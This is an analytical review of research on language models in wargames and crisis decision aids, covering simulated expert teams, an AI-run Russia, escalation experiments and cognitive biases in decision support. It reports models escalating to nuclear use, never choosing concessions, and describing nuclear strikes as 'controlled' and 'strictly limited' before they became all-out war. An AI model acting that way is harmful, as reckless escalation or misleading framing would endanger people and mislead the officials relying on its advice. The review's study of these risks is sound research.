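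The players advise the American president during a confrontation near Taiwan between a US carrier group and a crowd of Chinese militia boats. In the first move, they recommend rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they plan a response after the weapon misfires and causes casualties among the Chinese crews. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy, the training of its crew and China's attitude. Ten simulated teams of six played each combination, for a total of 80 games per setup. A single language model wrote each team's whole discussion.

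Lamparth and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between GPT-3.5 and the experts in how often they chose 16 of the 21 possible actions over the two moves. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. This does not show that the frequencies were the same. A model that matches the experts on most actions may also still differ from them on one that starts a war, and GPT-3.5 was more likely than the two newer models to fire on Chinese vessels.

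The simulated players' discussions were less lifelike than their choices. They made short statements, seldom responded to one another and rarely disagreed, even when told to debate. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change what the team did. Hogan and Brennen's hawks and doves did behave differently from each other, perhaps because each leader had an explicit goal and could propose any action in words.

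All three models are now old. Lamparth and colleagues expected more capable models to hold better discussions, as GPT-4 and GPT-4o already did, but they were more doubtful that extra training would make the models' strategic preferences predictable. The newer models matched the experts on fewer actions than GPT-3.5 did, so greater ability does not necessarily bring a closer resemblance to people. Because everyone played the American side, the experiment also does not test how well a language model or an expert can play China, which matters for Davis and Bracken's purposes.

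### The dispute over replacing players

Worman and Rooney (2025), in *Should I use AI in my wargame?*, sort uses of AI by whether analysts already understand the topic and whether the game method is familiar. Worman directs RAND's gaming center and Rooney is a political scientist there. They accept AI for running variations on a well-studied problem or drafting new materials for one, because people can check the results against other evidence. They object to an AI adversary because people are used to reading other people, so a team that faces a machine may end up learning about human-machine interaction instead of the conflict. They also point out that when two people interact, each has a mental picture of the other, and trouble starts when a picture is wrong. Davis and Bracken want AI to help with this problem, but Worman and Rooney think an AI adversary would make it worse.

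Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), of the Naval War College's wargaming department, take a similar view in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*. They warn that players who face an algorithm will try to "beat the machine", and that data on future war are too incomplete to justify the precision of a model's output. They do accept models that calculate likely results of common engagements before a game, and AI that sorts through notes afterwards. They see the value of a game in the players' conversations, and quote Admiral Nimitz, who said that prewar games at the college had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks. Many games with human players had missed those attacks, and a scenario generator would probably have missed them too, unless somebody had included deliberate suicide attacks in its list of conditions.

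Recent trials mostly support the milder half of this criticism. Language models do best at drafting. Meerveld and colleagues, in *Effective and responsible use of large language models in strategic wargaming* (2026), asked wargaming experts to compare texts written by people with texts from a language model, across several stages of preparing and running a game. For every task that allowed a comparison, the model's texts were as good or better. This result applies only to documents, not to playing Red. But people who can design wargames are scarce, so if a model can do some of the writing, more organizations can run games with human players.

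Refereeing has proved harder. In November 2025 NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway ran a three-phase experiment, which it describes in *From Strategy to Code* (2025). When AI played a complete game by itself, the story was coherent but the procedure failed at critical points. Working alongside people, the AI was good at teaching the rules but less good at carrying them out. The staff then rewrote the rules in a structured format, and compliance improved significantly, though the center published no figures to show by how much. Rewriting the rules takes little work, and a referee's mistakes are easy to spot when the rules are written down.

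Wolfe (2026), in *Playing the Adversary*, describes a game at George Mason University in which fifteen defense attachés and other military representatives from twelve NATO countries faced a Russia run by off-the-shelf ChatGPT 4.0. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The AI's instructions assigned weights to Russian institutions and a penalty for escalation. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels, protested at the United Nations, banned Arctic oil exports and released staged footage of the boarding. Some of the attachés wanted to keep pressing and others wanted restraint, which is the kind of argument a good Red team tries to provoke.

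The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia found the behavior coherent and much of it recognizable, but too rational. The AI's Russia made no nuclear threats, took no disproportionate risks and never seemed to act out of humiliation. It offered gas export terms to Poland, which does not buy liquefied gas from Russia, and cited a maritime treaty to justify a safety zone that the treaty does not allow for. Wolfe attributes part of the caution to the escalation penalty and part to language models' tendency to default to consensus. The proposed improvements include a profile of the leader, a clear objective, and a record of which options the AI rejected and why. Davis's models of Soviet leaders and of Saddam already had much of this.

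A better prompt or a newer model might therefore fix a good deal, but Wolfe still wouldn't know whether the result was accurate, which the report concedes is inherently difficult to establish. A human Red team has the same weakness, since a retired diplomat playing Putin is also guessing. The trial had no second group of attachés facing human opponents in the same scenario, so it shows that an AI can put officers under pressure, but not whether they learned more or less about Russia than they would have from a person.

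## How can a decision aid mislead people in a crisis?

Davis and Bracken want AI to help players understand adversaries who act on mistaken impressions, but their abstract does not discuss how a decision aid might mislead its own user. Davis had written about that problem with Jonathan Kulick of the RAND Graduate School in a 2003 paper on decision support for air commanders.

Judgmental biases are predictable errors that come from mental shortcuts. For example, people often judge how common something is by how easily they can recall a case of it, so a commander whose pilots have just bombed decoy tanks will probably overestimate the number of decoys. Kulick and Davis think a well-designed aid can warn its user about such errors or correct for them. But an aid can also cause errors that the user would not have made alone.

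### Errors that come from the aid

Kulick and Davis imagine an air commander whose software predicts that he will lose 3.04, 3.41 or 2.93 aircraft on the first day, depending on which of three plans of attack he chooses. The predictions use standard values for the enemy's air defenses, and the software could make better predictions if somebody entered data on the enemy's crews and maintenance. But the two decimal places make the predictions look final, so the commander doesn't ask for more data. Kulick and Davis think he probably would have asked if the screen had shown roughly 3, 3½ and 3.

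Another of his programs requires almost a hundred estimates of how likely the enemy's leaders are to react in various ways. He used 0.2 for all of them in an earlier campaign against a very different enemy, and things went well, so he tells his staff to use it again. The output looks like an assessment of the enemy's leaders, but the estimates aren't based on any information about them.

The way a decision aid displays results can also affect the decision. Suppose two plans each use 100 aircraft. Under one plan, 95 are left after the first day, 85 after the second and 70 after the third. Under the other, the numbers are 100, 90 and 60. Kulick and Davis expect the commander to choose the 70-survivor plan if the screen shows survivors and the 60-survivor plan if it shows losses, because people tend to avoid risks when they think about gains and accept them when they think about losses. The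 example fits that theory only loosely, since neither plan has a stated risk, but experiments show that this kind of wording can change what people choose.

Misjudging the likelihood of a rare event is a more worrying error in a nuclear crisis. Kulick and Davis describe an experiment in which health professionals interpreted a test for a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The test wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy people. Nearly half of the professionals thought that a person who tests positive has a 95 percent chance of being ill. The correct figure is about 2 percent, because about 50 healthy people in every 1,000 will test positive along with the one sick person. Preparations for a surprise nuclear attack are also rare, so a president could make the same mistake if an aid reported a fairly reliable sign of them. In a later experiment, people did much better when the problem used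 counts instead of percentages. Other researchers dispute that finding, and Kulick and Davis do not recommend a single format.

One of their remedies is to show more than one outcome for each option. Davis gives the example of an American commander approaching Baghdad. Military doctrine rates each plan by how it would do against the enemy's best response. A slow, deliberate attack is rated "marginal" and a fast thrust "very bad", so the commander would choose the slow attack. But the fast thrust would go very well if the enemy's army was ready to collapse. A display of the likely, best and worst outcomes of each plan shows the commander that the choice depends on the state of that army. This format could be risky in a nuclear crisis, where the worst outcome deserves much more weight and a column of best outcomes might tempt a leader to gamble.

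Kulick and Davis also want behavioral scientists and former commanders to review aids together, and want aids to include soft information, such as a report that enemy units are demoralized. They are cautious about how well debiasing works. Attempts to cure hindsight bias, the feeling of having known the outcome all along, have at best reduced it and sometimes made it worse. Some researchers think experienced people's mental shortcuts usually serve them well. Nobody had rigorously observed how senior commanders make decisions, partly because generals have little time for experiments. Applying these findings to a crisis between nuclear powers is therefore an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

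### One image of the adversary

The most important of these problems for Davis and Bracken is a fixed image of the opponent, which Davis calls the "tyranny of the best estimate". Intelligence is thin, officials are exhausted, and anyone who argues for a different view risks a reputation as too soft or too hawkish. Officials are also prone to mirror-imaging, or assuming that the opponent is like them. Before the Second World War, British analysts estimated how fast the German air force could expand from how fast their own could form efficient units. In July 1990, the American intelligence community's best estimate was that Saddam Hussein was ruthless but pragmatic, had become cautious, and mainly wanted money. A decision aid built on that estimate would have made it look more solid by attaching numbers to it.

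Davis and Arquilla therefore proposed in 1991 that analysts develop at least two models of the opponent and use both throughout the analysis and in the decision. This goes further than appointing a devil's advocate, which they regard as often ineffective. A group can listen politely and then return to its plan. Under their rule, the staff has to work out how each option would do against each model of the opponent, and nobody has to volunteer as the dissenter. Davis also warns against dropping one model because the other looks better at the moment, since leaders change their minds during a crisis.

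An invented example shows what the rule adds. Blue can take a firm posture, such as moving troops to the border, or a restrained one. An opportunistic Red attacks if it thinks Blue is weak, while a fearful Red attacks if it thinks Blue is about to strike. The table gives the chance that Red attacks.

| Blue's posture | If Red is opportunistic | If Red is fearful |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 40% | 10% |
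| Firm | 10% | 50% |

Let *q* be the probability that Red is fearful. The overall chance of an attack is then

firm: 0.10(1 − *q*) + 0.50*q* = 0.10 + 0.40*q*

restrained: 0.40(1 − *q*) + 0.10*q* = 0.40 − 0.30*q*

Firmness is safer only when the first figure is lower than the second, which happens when *q* is below 3/7, or about 43 percent. An aid that contains only the opportunistic Red will show that firmness cuts the risk from 40 percent to 10 percent, and its user will never learn that there is a threshold. Officials who know the threshold only have to decide whether the chance of a fearful Red is above or below 43 percent, and don't have to agree on the exact figure.

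Suppose Blue could also strengthen its defenses in ways that Red can see are useless for an attack, and that this would put the risk at 20 percent whether Red is opportunistic or fearful. This option is the safest whenever *q* is between 25 and 67 percent. But it is not the best option against either type of Red, so analysts who settle on a single model will reject it whichever model they choose. This is the strongest reason to keep both models until the decision.

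In practice all these numbers would be guesses. Davis, Kulick and Egner (2005), in *Implications of Modern Decision Science for Military Decision-Support Systems*, recommend exploratory analysis so that decisions hold up under uncertainty. Here that would mean varying the percentages in the table as well as *q*. A table can also contain mistakes. In 2003 Davis published one giving the chances that an adversary escalates under various conditions. Two of its rows list identical conditions but give different chances, 50 and 25 percent, and another combination of conditions is missing.

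Some historical evidence supports the rule. In *Extended Deterrence, Compellence and the "Old World Order"*, Arquilla and Davis (1992) applied two general models, a cautious "incrementalist" and an ambitious "conqueror", to four crises between 1903 and 1958. In 1935 the British saw Mussolini as an incrementalist with an ambitious Hitler behind him. But Mussolini wanted to rebuild a Roman empire, and Hitler's aims that year were far more modest. The League of Nations imposed economic sanctions but took no military action, and Mussolini conquered Ethiopia. Arquilla and Davis argue that Britain and the League could have hedged their policies if they had taken him more seriously.

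That is plausible, but Arquilla and Davis deliberately chose crises in which deterrence had failed, and they classified the aggressors in hindsight, so their study cannot show how often a second model would have helped, or how often it would have led a government to prepare for a conquest its adversary did not intend. In 2016 Davis still held that best estimates of adversaries have often been wrong, and that using alternative models encourages better-hedged strategies.

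### Language models as national leaders

A language model can play a leader and make decisions itself, or advise a person who makes them. Governments are much more likely to use one as an adviser in a crisis, but the best-known experiments on escalation have tested models as leaders.

In an early example, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, for *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, a single model ran eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. The countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack, and another language model described the consequences. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack and others with no incident. All five models showed some escalation, and it was often sudden and hard to predict. Countries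 got into arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. No people played the game, so the experiment does not show whether human leaders would have been more careful.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, consider calls to restrict such models premature. They are mainly interested in advice, such as when a staff officer asks a model how to deter Russia, but their experiment also put the model in charge of countries. They reran Rivera and colleagues' scenario without an initial incident, using the small model Mistral-7B, and scored each action from −2 for peace moves to 60 for nuclear attacks. They ran ten simulations for each setting.

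With the original instructions, the average escalation score was 6.37. Reducing the randomness of the model's output to the lowest level tested lowered the score by 48 percent. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before it acted lowered it by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks. That instruction added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. A short summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8 percent.

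These results show that users can easily make at least this model less aggressive. But if 50 words can change a model's behavior this much, an official who receives its advice needs to know what instructions it was given. A lower score is also not the same as better judgment, and Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they did not measure whether the countries achieved their other goals. Telling an aid always to look for de-escalation in effect builds in the assumption that the adversary is fearful. In the invented example above, restraint quadruples the risk of attack if Red is instead opportunistic.

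### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced one side's choice with a more extreme one and told only that side.

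At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and strategic nuclear threats occurred in 76 percent. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but never chose one. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and accidents escalated two of GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to that level.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them to the other models, but when there was a deadline it won 75 percent of its games and typically went as far as threatening strategic nuclear strikes. Officials who had tried it only in unhurried exercises would not have known what it might do under an ultimatum. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

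The models also misjudged each other in familiar ways. In one game, Claude was close to victory with one turn left after the current one. It thought GPT-5.2 might be losing its resolve, because GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat and not followed through. Claude also noted that "desperation may override those constraints", but it predicted only a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won. Claude had considered another way its opponent might behave but failed to prepare for it, much as a committee might hear a devil's advocate and then carry on with its plan.

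The written reasoning can also mislead. On the last turn of another game, GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes and described them as "controlled" and "strictly limited". An accident then turned them into all-out war. In a briefing paper, those words could have made the option sound much safer than it was.

Panda and Reddie (2026), a nuclear policy analyst and a wargaming researcher, doubt that games between language models reveal much about human crises. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, they argue that these games provide data on the models, whereas wargames exist to study human judgment. They find the escalation unsurprising, since published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. They are right that Payne's 95 percent is not an estimate of what people would do,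 but it still matters for decision aids because an adviser's habits can affect a crisis even if they are nothing like a human leader's.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suggest instead that escalation is "a function of game objectives, not model disposition". They work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and ran a game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They avoided war again when one of the states, Red, was given new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons against each other only when Red had an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

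They ran each version only a few times and say this cannot settle the question. Unlike in their game, Payne's players had goals built into the scenarios and chose their moves from a menu. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the type of move separately.

Payne's rules lend their hypothesis some support. On each turn, territory shifts toward the side that chose the more escalatory action, and a large enough lead wins the game outright. The models could see the results of earlier turns, so they could have learned that escalation was rewarded. The models' dispositions evidently matter as well, because in one scenario about protecting an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling, while Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats in a game that lasted 16 turns.

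If League and Dawson are even partly right, the problem is likely to affect advisers too, because officials who ask for advice usually have an objective. A president who asks how to force Red out of a disputed province gives the aid the kind of goal that preceded nuclear use in League and Dawson's game.

### From player to adviser

None of these experiments tested how a person responds to a model's advice. Lamparth and colleagues came closer, since their simulated teams made recommendations to an American president, but no human president read them. A person might reject a reckless suggestion or accept a bad one because it is well written. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, Payne said that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that models already advise strategists and shape their discussions.

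Rivera and colleagues worry that officials could come to rely on a model so heavily that it effectively makes the decisions. Rautenbach (2025) raises a similar concern in *Play to prevent* about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. He points to Lavender, an Israeli system that generated lists of targets in Gaza. Six unnamed intelligence officers said that human checks sometimes took as little as 20 seconds, though their account is largely unverified. Approving a target is also a much narrower task than deciding how to answer a nuclear threat, which a leader would presumably discuss with other people.

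Rautenbach proposes running wargames in which some human players have AI decision support and others do not, and repeating them often enough to compare the results. These games could also test the two-model rule by giving some players an aid with one image of Red and others an aid with two. The two images would need to come from different sources. League and Dawson point out that every copy of a language model has the same biases, so a team that asks one model for both images may get the same mistake in both.
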